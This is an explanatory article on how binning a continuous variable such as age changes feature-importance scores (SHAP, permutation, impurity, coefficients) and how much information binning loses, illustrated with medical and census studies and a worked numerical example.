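# Feature importance when a variable and its binned version are both in the model, and what binning loses

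## Importance scores, binned variables and the example used throughout

Feature importance is a family of scores that rank the inputs of a predictive model, or of a prediction task, by how much the predictions depend on them. A model here is any rule that turns recorded data into a prediction, such as the chance that a patient's cancer returns, and a feature is one of its input variables. Medical researchers often publish the ranking as a bar chart, which becomes hard to interpret when two features carry the same information. A common cause is binning, in which an analyst cuts a continuous measurement such as age into ranges such as "under 50" and "50 to 59", then keeps both the original and the binned version in the dataset as separate features.

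Dou and Liu (2026), in *Development and evaluation of explainable machine learning models for predicting prognosis*, built models to predict whether patients with primary biliary cholangitis, a chronic liver disease, would stay in remission or get worse. Their records on 7,905 patients included age, and they added an age-group column with four ranges: under 50, 50 to 59, 60 to 69, and 70 or over. They argued that risk does not rise evenly with age and that clinically meaningful boundaries would help a model find the turning points. A screening step based on feature importance then kept age and dropped age group. Age ranks sixth among the eight bars in their final chart, and a reader who sees only the chart cannot tell that the data also included age group.

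In other studies both versions reach the final model. *DaRenCa risk score* (Hedegaard, Petersson and colleagues, 2026) models the return of kidney cancer after surgery in 2,782 Danish patients. The model's nine features include tumour size in millimetres and pT stage, the pathologist's category for how far the tumour has grown. While the tumour is confined to the kidney, stage is size cut into ranges, with boundaries at 4 and 7 centimetres. From T3 upwards, stage instead records growth into veins or surrounding tissue. Size and stage were both among the four strongest features, ahead of age, body-mass index and smoking. Because size defines the lower stages, we can't tell from stage's score alone how high it would have scored without size in the model. Hedegaard and colleagues also used the ranking to choose the features, keeping those that together made up at least 95% of the total importance.

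### Where the pairs come from

Many pairs of a variable and its binned version come from medicine, where doctors act on categories. *Predicting Depression in Patients With Knee Osteoarthritis Using Machine Learning* bins body-mass index at the World Health Organization's limits and blood pressure by the stages of a hypertension guideline. It also dichotomises the time people took on a sit-to-stand test, splitting it into two ranges at ten seconds. A dataset that keeps the raw measurement beside the guideline category has a redundant pair. Analysts also create categories deliberately, as Dou and Liu did.

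Merging datasets produces a looser kind of overlap, in which two columns cover the same condition but neither is a binned version of the other. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* joins two sources, one with clinically diagnosed hypertension and the other with self-reported high blood pressure. It keeps both columns because the two measures are not equivalent, and fills in a constant value for each patient in the column their source lacked.

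Some datasets already contain a duplicate variable. UCI Adult, a US census extract and standard benchmark, has one column for education and another that holds the same levels as numbers. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) deleted the numeric column before computing any scores, reasoning that keeping it would split the same information between two columns and distort the rankings.

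Patel also points out, more generally, that people read an importance score as a statement about a quantity, such as a person's age, while the software computes it on whatever coding of that quantity someone chose earlier. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a case in which binning age lowered its weight from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth, with the model and the scoring procedure unchanged. Coding can also change the number of bars in an importance chart, because many programs turn a binned variable into several yes-or-no columns, one for each range. In *Machine learning and deep learning–based prediction of hypertension*, a study of Bangladesh, the age groups 18–34 and 60+ therefore take the top two places in one chart as if they were separate features.

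Redundant features carry some or all of the same information about the outcome. Analysts usually look for them with the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. But *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) warns that strongly dependent features may have a correlation near zero. For example, a binned column that records only whether someone's weight lies in a middle band may show no correlation with weight, although weight determines it completely. Redundancy can also involve three columns at once. *Predicting Childhood Obesity Based on Single and Multiple Well-Child Visit Data* calculated birth BMI from birth weight and birth height, so any two of the three determine the third. It found no extremely strong correlation between any two features,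 and the three columns ranked second, third and fourth.

### Five ways to score a feature

A global score describes importance over a whole dataset, and a local score describes importance for one prediction. Five methods matter for binned variables.

Regression coefficients are the oldest importance scores. In a linear model, a feature's coefficient is the change in the predicted outcome when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. Analysts usually standardise features measured in different units so that their coefficients can be compared. One proposed rule is that importance in a linear model should equal the squared coefficient. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) traces this rule to the statisticians Verdinelli and Wasserman.

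Impurity importance is calculated from decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data at thresholds such as "age above 62". Each split reduces the prediction error, and a feature's score is the sum of the reductions from all the splits on that feature. In XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many trees, this quantity is called gain. *Predicting Body mass index classification from physical fitness indicators using machine learning* gives the usual formula, a feature's total gain divided by the total gain of all features.

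To compute a feature's permutation importance, the analyst shuffles its values among the people in the data and records how much a fixed model's error rises. In *Prospective prediction of first onset of major depressive disorder in midlife*, shuffling the neuroticism score multiplied one model's classification error by about 1.125.

Refitting without a feature means training a new model on the remaining features. *Incorporating longitudinal history of risk factors into atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk prediction* reports such a test on a heart-disease model, with performance measured as the probability that the model ranks a person who falls ill above one who does not. This probability fell to 0.769 without age and to 0.777 without the history of systolic blood pressure. Age therefore ranked first, but the confidence intervals around the two figures overlap almost entirely, so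 the order is less certain than it looks on a chart.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a payout among players. The analyst adds the features one at a time, notes how much each contributes when it enters, and averages over all possible orders. The results sum to the total. SHAP is the family of methods and software that applies this rule to single predictions, giving each feature a share of the gap between one person's prediction and the average prediction. These values are local, and the usual SHAP bar chart shows the average of their absolute values for each feature. In *Targeted cystatin C testing for large negative eGFR discordance*, a kidney-function study, this average is 0.887 for the top feature and 0.354 for the second.

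These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six local methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every such method makes assumptions, and the first to state is what "absent" means for a feature that the model cannot run without.

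### What a reader may want to know

Part of the disagreement disappears once the question is clear. Someone auditing a model wants to know which features it uses, whether or not it should use them. A scientist may care little about the model and want to know how much information a feature carries about the outcome. Molnar and colleagues showed the difference with a simulation. They generated twenty features and an outcome unrelated to any of them, then trained XGBoost on a sample so small that it fitted the noise. SHAP gave importance to the features the model had come to use. Permutation importance, computed on fresh data, gave them none, because using them did not improve accuracy. Both results are correct, but it is a mistake to read the SHAP chart as a finding about the data.

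The question about the data itself has two versions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area carry some of the same information. A data buyer who wants to know what each column adds to the other will give both lower scores because of this overlap, but someone who only wants to know which columns predict prices has no reason to lower them.

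Doctors and policymakers usually also want to know which interventions would change the outcome. Importance scores do not show this without causal assumptions that studies rarely state, as Sarpong and Commey note. *Explainable machine learning for stroke risk prediction* mistakenly presents a SHAP plot as showing the "causal contribution" behind a single prediction. *Targeted cystatin C testing for large negative eGFR discordance* is more careful, stating that its SHAP patterns describe how the fitted model used its predictors. A causal reading is especially odd for binned variables, since changing a patient's recorded category from T1 to T2 does not change the tumour.

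### The running example

Real datasets rarely come with a known right answer, so it helps to have an invented one in which simple arithmetic supplies it. Let the outcome be

Y = X + 0.85Z + noise,

where X and Z are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise averages zero and has no relation to either. One can picture X as age on a standardised scale, Z as a blood test and Y as a measure of illness. B is the dichotomised version of X and records only whether X lies above its median. Since that median is 0, B keeps the sign of X and discards its size.

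Explained variance is the part of the outcome's variance that a feature, or a set of features, can predict. The best prediction of Y from X alone is X, because Z and the noise average out to zero, and the variance of that prediction is 1.00. The best prediction from Z alone is 0.85Z, whose variance is 0.85² = 0.7225, or about 0.72, so X ranks first. Together they explain 1.72, the sum of the two, because X and Z share no information. The noise adds to the variance of Y but is unpredictable, so its size doesn't affect these figures.

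When X and Z are the only variables in the model, the other scores rank them in the same order. The table assumes plenty of data and a model that has learned the formula without fitting the noise.

| Score | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, each feature alone | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Squared regression coefficient | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Impurity importance in a large tree (approximate) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
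| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| Refitting without the feature (rise in mean squared error) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Shapley value of explained variance | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Permutation importance is twice as large as the scores in the other rows because shuffling replaces each row's X with another row's instead of removing it, and the difference between two independent draws has variance 2. Average absolute SHAP values are in the units of Y rather than squared units, which makes the gap between X and Z look narrower. A standard normal variable is 0.80 from its mean on average, and 0.85 times that is 0.68.

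Using B can reverse the ranking. If B replaces X, Z ranks first because B keeps only about 64% of the variance that X explains. If B is added alongside X, the best possible predictions are exactly as good as before, but some scores rank X below Z. Much of the theory of importance excludes this second case, in which one feature (B) is an exact function of another (X). Reyero Lobo and colleagues, for example, assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, so that the problem of assigning importance is well defined, and they suggest filtering out repeated features beforehand where necessary.

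## How much information binning destroys

B is an exact function of X, so it cannot carry more information about Y than X does. Anyone who knows X can work out B and then use any rule that predicts Y from B. This result, called the data-processing inequality, holds for every outcome, every distribution and every way of cutting X into ranges.

The formal version uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. A vertical bar marks what someone already knows, so I(B; Y | X) is the information that B adds for a person who has X. The total information in the pair is the same whichever variable comes first:

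I(X; Y) + I(B; Y | X) = I(B; Y) + I(X; Y | B)

B adds no information about Y once X is known, so the second term on the left is zero, which leaves I(X; Y) = I(B; Y) + I(X; Y | B). The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality holds. That term is also exactly the information lost by binning, which is the information about Y in the differences in X among people in the same bin.

Explained variance divides in the same way. The best prediction of Y from X is the average Y among people with that value of X. The best prediction from a bin is the average of those predictions in the bin. The variance of the predictions from X equals the variance between bins plus the average variance within them. Binning loses the second part, which is zero only if everyone within each bin has the same best prediction from X.

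Both results concern the best possible prediction. A model that can only fit straight lines, or one trained on data from very few people, may predict better from B than from X, and some arguments for binning depend on this.

Binning does not remove measurement error. The binned column is computed only from the noisy reading, so it cannot contain more information about the true value than the reading does. *Overcoming the pitfalls of categorizing continuous variables in ecology, evolution and behaviour* (2024) gives the example of a student who measures 500 lizards to within 3 millimetres, then calls a 41-millimetre lizard small and a 42-millimetre one medium. The measurement error can put a lizard near the boundary in the wrong category.

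### The share of a straight-line effect that survives

If the effect of X is a straight line, the share of explained variance that binning keeps is the variance of the bin means of X divided by the variance of X. In the running example, the variance of X is 1. People above the median have an average X of √(2/π) = 0.798, and people below it have an average of −0.798. The variance of these two means is 0.798², or 2/π = 0.637, so B keeps about 64% of the variance X explains. The other 36% comes from variation within the two halves, which B loses because it gives the same value to a person at 0.1 and a person at 2.5.

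The calculation extends to any number of bins. If a bin runs from a to b and holds a proportion p of the people, the mean of a standard normal variable within it is (φ(a) − φ(b))/p, where φ is the height of the bell curve. The share kept is the sum, over all bins, of p times the squared mean. With three equal groups, the boundaries lie at ±0.431, where the curve has height 0.364. The outer means are therefore ±1.091, the middle mean is zero, and the share kept is two thirds of 1.091², or 0.79.

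Equal-sized groups are easy to make but lose slightly more information than necessary. Cox (1957) asked where to place the boundaries so that the groups retain as much information as possible, and gave numerical recommendations for a normally distributed variable. The best boundaries put more people in the middle groups. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* explains that this makes the outer groups smaller and therefore more extreme.

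| Number of bins | Share kept, equal-count bins | Share kept, best-placed cuts | Percentage of people in each bin, best-placed cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 50, 50 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 27, 46, 27 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 16, 34, 34, 16 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 11, 24, 30, 24, 11 |

Adding a third bin recovers more information than adding any later bin, and ten equal-count bins keep 0.96 of the original information. With three or more bins, choosing the boundaries carefully adds only about 0.02. With two bins, a boundary far from the middle loses a lot of information. An 80/20 split keeps 0.49, and a 90/10 split keeps only 0.34. Clinical cut-offs often divide people this unevenly because they separate a small high-risk group from everyone else.

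The information lost also depends on the shape of the variable's distribution. Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, simulated how efficiently a two-way split estimates a straight-line effect, where efficiency is the precision of the estimate relative to ordinary regression. Efficiency was 75% for a uniform variable, 63% for a normal one and about 50% for two symmetric distributions with long tails. In a long-tailed variable, a few people with extreme values account for much of the variance, and a median split groups them with people just past the middle. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, cite a figure of 48% for the exponential distribution, which has one long tail.

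The abstract of Cohen (1983), *The Cost of Dichotomization*, gives the figure for a normally distributed feature as 0.647 instead of 0.637. This is evidently a misprint, because the same abstract gives 0.405, the square of 0.637, for splitting both the feature and the outcome. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, point out that squaring is also a mistake, because the loss from splitting both variables depends on their correlation. Their formula gives 0.43 when the original correlation is 0.40.

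### What the loss does to real analyses

MacCallum and colleagues illustrate the loss with a sample of 50 people drawn from a simulated population in which X and Y had a correlation of 0.40. In the sample, the correlation was 0.30, with a p-value of 0.03. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the variables were unrelated, and researchers usually count anything below 0.05 as evidence of a relationship.) When they split X at its median into two groups of 25, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the p-value rose to 0.15, so a researcher using the split data would have reported no relationship.

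Over many such samples, the test would detect the relationship 84% of the time with X and 63% of the time with the split version. An analyst who kept X continuous could drop 18 of the 50 people and still detect the relationship as often as the split version does with all 50. Those 18 people are 36% of the sample, in line with the 36% of explained variance that a median split discards.

In a single small sample, though, the split version may have the higher correlation by chance. MacCallum and colleagues measured how often this happens by drawing 10,000 samples for each of several combinations of sample size and true correlation. With 50 people, the split version had the higher correlation in 24% of samples when the true correlation was 0.30, and in 41% when it was 0.10. With 300 people and a true correlation of 0.50, this happened in only 2 of the 10,000 samples. A small study that ranks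 features by correlation will therefore often place the binned version of a weak predictor above the original, and that ranking is not evidence that the bins suit the data.

Medical data show similar losses. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) gives an example from primary biliary cirrhosis, the former name of the liver disease that Dou and Liu studied. The example uses bilirubin, a pigment that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. A model with bilirubin as a continuous feature explained 31% more of the variability than one that split it at the median.

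This figure is based on Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei's analysis of a drug trial with 207 patients, of whom 105 died. They fitted three survival models, each with the treatment, two yes-or-no features, age and bilirubin. Explained variation was 0.465 with median splits and 0.608 with continuous variables. The 31% is thus a relative increase, equal to 14 percentage points, from keeping both age and bilirubin continuous. The continuous model also used the logarithm of bilirubin, because a straight line fitted poorly. They note that the figures are slight overestimates, since they built and judged the models on the same patients.

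Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*, avoided that problem by testing their models on new people. They used British general-practice records to predict ten-year risk of hip fracture and cardiovascular disease, training on patients in England and testing on patients in Scotland. To see how the amount of data mattered, they drew 200 training samples at each of four sizes, ranging from 25 to 2,000 people who had the event. They measured accuracy by the c-index, the same kind of ranking probability as in the earlier heart-disease example. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

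The continuous features in the hip-fracture models were age and body-mass index. These are the average results on the Scottish women:

| Handling of the continuous features | 25 fractures in training sample | 2,000 fractures in training sample |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, straight line | 0.868 | 0.888 |
| Five equal groups | 0.849 | 0.875 |
| Four equal groups | 0.841 | 0.863 |
| Three equal groups | 0.822 | 0.839 |
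| Split at the median | 0.765 | 0.786 |
| Split at the best-fitting point | 0.763 | 0.772 |

Accuracy rises with the number of groups, as the variance calculation predicts, and most of the gain comes from adding a third group. Age accounts for nearly all of the loss. When Collins and colleagues split age alone and left body-mass index continuous, the large-sample score was only 0.798. The English women in the training data had an average age of 51, so a median split puts a woman of 55 in the same group as a woman of 90.

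For cardiovascular disease the drop was smaller, from 0.814 to 0.760. Collins and colleagues calculated that, over a range of plausible treatment thresholds, the continuous models would find a net 5 to 10 more cases per 1,000 people than the median-split models, with no extra unnecessary treatment.

### Choosing the cut-point that fits best

Many analysts choose the boundary that best separates the outcomes, usually the one with the smallest p-value, and call it the optimal cut-point. Each boundary they test adds another chance of a false positive. Ten independent tests of a useless feature, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would produce at least one 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring boundaries overlap, so they are not independent, but a search may try dozens of them. Royston and colleagues put the resulting false-positive rate at 25 to 50%. The statistician Frank Harrell,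 in a list of objections on the Vanderbilt Biostatistics site, warns that when the smallest p-value is 0.05, the true error rate can easily be above one half.

The search also exaggerates the effect of features that do matter. In the hip-fracture samples with 25 events, best-fitting splits scored 0.857 on the data used to choose them and 0.763 in Scotland, a drop of 0.094. The scores for median splits and continuous features each dropped by only 0.034. The other 0.06 of apparent accuracy came from searching for the boundary. Importance scores computed on the same data will contain the same exaggeration.

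The best boundaries are unstable. In the cirrhosis trial, the best boundary for age was 45 when Royston and colleagues looked at age alone, and 65 once they adjusted for the other features. They also tried a method designed to remove the bias that comes from choosing the best boundary. It divides the patients at random into halves, finds the best boundary in each half and uses it to classify the patients in the other. In 41 of 50 repetitions, one half gave a boundary near 52 and the other a boundary near 65, so a patient of 60 could count as old or young depending on the half. With the single best boundary, older patients appeared to die at 4.2 times the rate of younger ones, while the median estimate from the split-half method was 1.8 times.

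Such instability also makes studies hard to compare. Royston and colleagues cite a review of breast-cancer research that found 19 different boundaries for one tumour marker, the proportion of cells that are copying their DNA. "High" could therefore mean something different from one paper to the next, and the marker's importance could differ too.

To avoid this kind of bias, Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, a letter to a cancer journal, recommends setting the boundaries without looking at the data. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* confirms that a median or other preset percentile does not introduce it. Binning still loses information, because the groups are just as coarse.

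### When binning costs little or helps

Binning loses nothing when the true effect is a step and the analyst cuts at the step. Suppose that, unlike in the running example, Y = S + noise, where S is +1 for people above the median of X and −1 for people below it. The best prediction is the same for everyone in a given half, so B explains all of the available variance, which is 1.00. A flexible model of X also explains 1.00, but a straight line in X explains only 0.64, the same 2/π as before. In a linear regression, B would therefore predict Y better than X does, even though X contains all the information in B.

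This advantage depends on finding the right boundary. If the step lies at the median and the analyst cuts at the 60th percentile, B keeps two thirds of the effect. If the cut is at the 75th percentile, B keeps one third. Altman and Royston see no good reason in general to expect a medical measurement to have such a step, or the step to lie at the median. A preset clinical boundary is easier to justify if it matches a real change in the disease or its treatment, and *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* lists this among the advantages of categories.

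Some features lose little from binning even without a clear step. *Use of generalised additive models to categorise continuous variables in clinical prediction* compares continuous and binned versions of two measurements on 545 validation patients, using the area under the curve, which serves as the c-index for a yes-or-no outcome. Respiratory rate scored 0.634 as a continuous feature and 0.638 in three categories. The level of carbon dioxide in the blood scored 0.825 as a continuous feature, 0.779 in three categories and 0.810 in four. Respiratory rate was a much weaker predictor even when continuous, so binning had less information to remove, and its two scores are too close to show that either version is better.

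People more often bin because an effect is curved. Dou and Liu added age groups for this reason, and a linear model can't fit a curve without extra terms. In the extreme case, Y depends on X², so risk is high at both ends and low in the middle. A straight line in X then explains none of the effect, while three equal groups capture 22% of it and five capture 47%. Bergman (2012) makes a related argument that when variables are not normally distributed, a well-chosen split can reveal relationships that would otherwise stay hidden.

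But a linear model can follow a curve without bins. The analyst can add a squared term, which captures the whole effect in this example, or use a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. Two groups cannot show a curve, because two averages can show only a rise or a fall. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* adds that some analysts wrongly regard categories as free of assumptions. Using categories means assuming that risk is flat within each range and jumps at the boundary, which is less plausible than a straight line for most measurements.

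Another argument for binning is that it suits small samples and bedside use. Vîrtosu, Crișan and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, studied 870 patients in a coronary care unit, only 16 of whom caught an infection in the unit. They gave each patient one point for a heart that pumped out less than 40% of its blood with each beat, one for diabetes, one for a urinary catheter and one for a stay of more than five days. A nurse can add this up without a computer. Vîrtosu and colleagues fixed the boundaries and weights in advance, so they did not have to estimate coefficients from 16 infections. They argue that so few infections cannot support the assumptions a continuous model would need about the shape of each effect.

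They did not compare the score with a continuous model, and the results of Collins and colleagues cast doubt on the binning part of the argument. With only 25 events, the continuous hip-fracture models still beat the median splits by 0.868 to 0.765. A straight line and a two-way split each need one coefficient, and using more groups adds coefficients, so binning does not reduce the number to estimate. Elaborate curves do work less well in small samples. With 25 cardiovascular events, splines scored 0.771 and straight lines 0.792, but both did better than median splits, at 0.730. The coronary-unit score probably benefits most from its fixed weights, which an analyst could also use with continuous features.

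Doctors who need a simple rule can have one without binning the inputs. Collins and colleagues recommend keeping features continuous while building the model, then converting the finished model into a points system. Royston and colleagues divide patients into groups only at the end, by predicted risk. In the cirrhosis trial, this gave four groups, with three-year survival ranging from about 25% to 90%.

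Gelman and Park defend categories as a way to explain results to the public. They compare the average outcome in the top quarter or third of X with the average in the bottom quarter or third, and leave out the middle. If X is normally distributed and each end group contains 27% of people, this comparison is 81% as efficient as regression. The best three-way split in the table has the same efficiency, because the middle group's average X is zero and so adds nothing to the variance between bins. They offer the comparison as a supplement to regression.

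The psychologist Gary McClelland rejected even this use in a reply that Gelman published in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea*. An analyst can run the regression on the continuous variable and report the predicted difference between an average person in the top group and one in the bottom group. This is just as easy for the public to understand, and the estimate is more precise. McClelland also calculated that the three-way comparison loses efficiency as the relationship gets stronger, because the spread of X inside each group adds to the noise. He considers this loss trivial for correlations below 0.5, which covers most of social science. His more serious objection is that binning two correlated predictors biases the estimated effects of both. Gelman answered that he too prefers to model continuous data and regards the categories as a convenience.

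Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, often uses a kind of binning that is harmless for almost any purpose. The method must test many possible splits, so to save time, boosting programs often sort each feature into a few hundred narrow ranges and test only the boundaries between them. LightGBM, another popular program, uses up to 255 ranges by default. For a normally distributed variable, that many equal-count bins keep more than 99.9% of a straight-line effect. The trees can also combine ranges to follow a curve or find a threshold, so adding hand-made age groups usually gives such a model little new information.

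### How common coarse binning remains

Statisticians have warned against coarse binning for decades, with little success. In *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, Ma, Dhiman and colleagues (2023) reviewed 118 clinical prediction models published in July 2020. Researchers had binned at least one continuous feature in 67 of them (57%), and every continuous feature in 42 of those. Forty used only two groups, which loses the most information. The review excluded studies that used only machine learning, so the proportion among boosted-tree models may differ. Ma and colleagues thought practice was unlikely to have improved by 2023, because no major initiative had addressed the problem since.

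Ma and colleagues found that 56 of the 67 studies gave no rationale for binning, and only four reported using clinical cut-offs. Sixty-two reported no check on the shape of the effect, so readers cannot tell whether a threshold or a curve justified the categories.

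## What happens to importance when the binned version replaces the original

When an analyst replaces X with B in the running example, Z ranks first, with an explained variance of 0.72 against B's 0.64. Age and the blood test still relate to the illness as before, but B records each age only as "younger" or "older", and its score reflects how well that coarser record predicts Y.

The table compares the scores in the two models. The second model predicts 0.80 + 0.85Z for people above the median and −0.80 + 0.85Z for people below it.

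| Score | X | B in place of X | Z in either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, each feature alone | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Squared regression coefficient, features standardised | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Impurity importance in a large tree (approximate) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Permutation importance | 2.00 | 1.27 | 1.45 |
| Refitting without the feature | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

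Z's score is the same in both models because Z is independent of X. A chart of each variable's share of total impurity importance would still show Z rising from 42% to 53%, but only because the total is smaller.

The coefficient row depends on how B is coded. Programs usually code a two-way category as 0 and 1, which makes B's coefficient 1.60, the gap between the average outcomes of the two halves. That is larger than Z's 0.85 and the 1.00 that X had, so a reader who compares raw coefficients could conclude that binning made age more important. Standardising B lowers its coefficient to 0.80.

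The average absolute SHAP value does not fall when a median split replaces X. In this example, a bin's SHAP value is the average of the values its members had when the model used X. Those values were all positive above the median and all negative below it, so averaging within each half leaves the average absolute value unchanged. It shrinks only when a bin mixes positive and negative values. With three equal groups, the middle group contains both, and the average absolute value falls to 0.73. By this measure three bins look less important than two, although they keep more information. Separating the top 20% from everyone else gives 0.56, which puts B below Z.

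### What binning does to one person's explanation

These averages hide large changes for individuals. With X in the model, a person with X = 2.5 has a SHAP value of 2.5 for that feature, and a person with X = 0.1 has a value of 0.1. With B in the model, both have 0.80. Binning makes the unusual person look typical and gives the nearly average person a larger SHAP value.

Replacing X with its binned version B can move the feature up or down the ranking in an individual explanation. For someone with X = 2.5 and Z = 1.5, Z contributes 1.28, and X ranks first until B replaces it, when Z ranks first. For someone with X = 0.1 and Z = 0.6, Z contributes 0.51 and ranks first when X is used, but B ranks first after the replacement. Across the population, X ranks first for 55% of people and B for 65%. A feature can therefore rank lower in most global rankings after binning and still rank first in more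 individual explanations.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* describes a 22-year-old in American data on public health insurance. Age had a noticeable SHAP value when the explanation used the exact number, because 22 is low for that dataset. When the explanation used a wide age range instead, 22 no longer stood out and the SHAP value became negligible, even though the model had not changed.

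Binning can also change individual ages considerably. Patel divided age in the UCI Adult census data into three groups of equal size and replaced each age with the midpoint of its group's range. The top group ran from 44 to 90, so the model received 67 for a 45-year-old. The average change was 6.4 years.

### Retraining the model on binned age

In the 22-year-old's case, the model had learned from exact ages and only the input to the explanation changed. An analyst who bins age before training gets a different model, which may learn to rely on other features. Hwang, Bell and colleagues, whose paper includes the 22-year-old's case, also tested this. They trained XGBoost on 2018 census survey records of 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000. They then made several versions of the data with age binned in both the training and test sets, some with bins of equal width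 and others with equal numbers of people in each bin. For each version, they trained a new model and computed SHAP values.

With more bins, age had a higher average SHAP value and a better average rank, and it was the top feature for a much larger percentage of people. This is expected, because wider bins lose more information about age. Wide bins are also more likely to mix people whose ages push the prediction up with people whose ages push it down, which lowers the average size of SHAP values.

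With five or ten bins, age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. The dataset has only eight features, so the ranking must count columns, and Hwang and colleagues had turned each of the five categorical features into several yes-or-no columns. Age can therefore move several places by passing the columns of a single feature. A more informative result is that age frequently dropped by three to five places for people for whom it had ranked first before binning.

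Binning changed age's rank more for some people than for others. With equal-width bins, the rank changed most in the third age range. The effect also differed between people the model classified correctly and those it misclassified. Among people who earned over $50,000 but whom the model predicted to earn less, age ranked fifth or lower for many, with four bins and with seven. An average over the whole dataset would not show which groups the choice of bins affects most.

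Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they merged categories of race. Their baseline model used four categories, which were White, Black, Asian and Other. For each alternative, they kept one category separate, merged the rest, and retrained the model. The average SHAP value of race fell in every version. When they kept only White separate, the average fell slightly, but far fewer people had race as their most important feature. When they kept only Asian separate, both figures fell substantially, but among the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average SHAP value was higher than in the baseline. Hwang and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately choose bins to hide a model's reliance on a protected feature from an auditor.

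Patel's results suggest that such large moves are not typical. He trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on exact ages, then gave it binned ages and used SHAP to explain its predictions for 120 people. His version of SHAP relies on random sampling, so its values vary slightly between runs. He measured this noise first, and he notes that Hwang and colleagues had not compared their effects with noise of this kind. In all six of his binned versions, the typical change in age's SHAP value was larger than the noise. It was 2.4 times the noise with ten equal-count bins and 59 times with three equal-width bins. But the order of the features hardly changed. The median rank correlation between the explanations before and after binning was at least 0.979 in every version, and the typical person's top three features stayed the same.

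Several differences in design help explain the contrast. Patel kept each of his 12 features in a single column, so age could move at most 11 places in the ranking. He also reported results for the typical person, whereas Hwang and colleagues highlighted the extremes. Even so, with three equal-width bins, age moved at least one place for 80% of people. His forest had also not been trained on the binned ages. When he trained a second forest on them, age's share of the explanation typically changed by about 2%, roughly double the change for a comparable binning with the original forest. He warns that this comparison changes both the model and the coding, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

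Checking accuracy would not have revealed any of this. The second forest scored 0.9126 on new data, against 0.9138 for the forest trained on exact ages. Even with the original forest, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, while for between 45% and 94%, age's SHAP value changed clearly but the class stayed the same.

### The number of bins can reorder the features

Hwang et al. and Patel each binned one feature at a time, but Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, binned nearly all of them because their proposed importance score works only with categories. The score, called usefulness, counts the combinations of inputs for which changing only one feature would change the model's classification. With continuous features, the number of combinations would be infinite. They cut each feature into three to six ranges of equal width,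 trained 20 decision trees for each number of ranges, and averaged the scores.

In data on Californian house prices, the average number of people per household ranked second in importance with three bins. This surprised Capdevielle and Cifuentes because other analyses of the dataset put location second. Latitude and longitude became more important as the number of bins increased. Three equal bands of latitude in California each span about 350 kilometres from north to south, so a single band contains both rich and poor neighbourhoods. Accuracy also rose, from 0.794 with three bins to 0.836 with six.

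In the UCI Adult data, a person's family relationship (husband, wife, own child and so on) was among the top three features with five or six bins. With three or four bins, marital status seemed to take its place. Capdevielle and Cifuentes suggest that coarse binning made the relationship column less informative and that marital status, which overlaps with it, made up for the lost information. Their procedure also binned columns that were already categorical. The relationship column has six categories, so six bins can keep them separate, but three bins must merge some of them, whether or not they have anything in common.

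These rankings do not isolate the effect of binning perfectly. Capdevielle and Cifuentes allowed the trees more leaves as the number of bins grew, so trees with more bins were also larger. The score also weights every possible combination of inputs equally, including combinations that few or no real people have. Still, a reader who saw only the three-bin chart of house prices would have underestimated the importance of location because of the width of the bins.

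### LIME bins features by default

Some explanations involve binning even when the analyst has left every feature continuous. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a popular alternative to SHAP for explaining single predictions. To explain the prediction for one person, it generates artificial cases, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model that gives more weight to the cases most like that person. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. By default, according to its documentation, LIME cuts each continuous feature at its quartiles, making four bins with equal numbers of cases. The linear model's only input for each feature is then whether the artificial case falls in the same bin as the person.

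In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out what this procedure produces when the number of artificial cases is large. People who fall in the same bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random noise, however different their exact values and predictions are, while nearly identical values on either side of a bin boundary can get quite different explanations.

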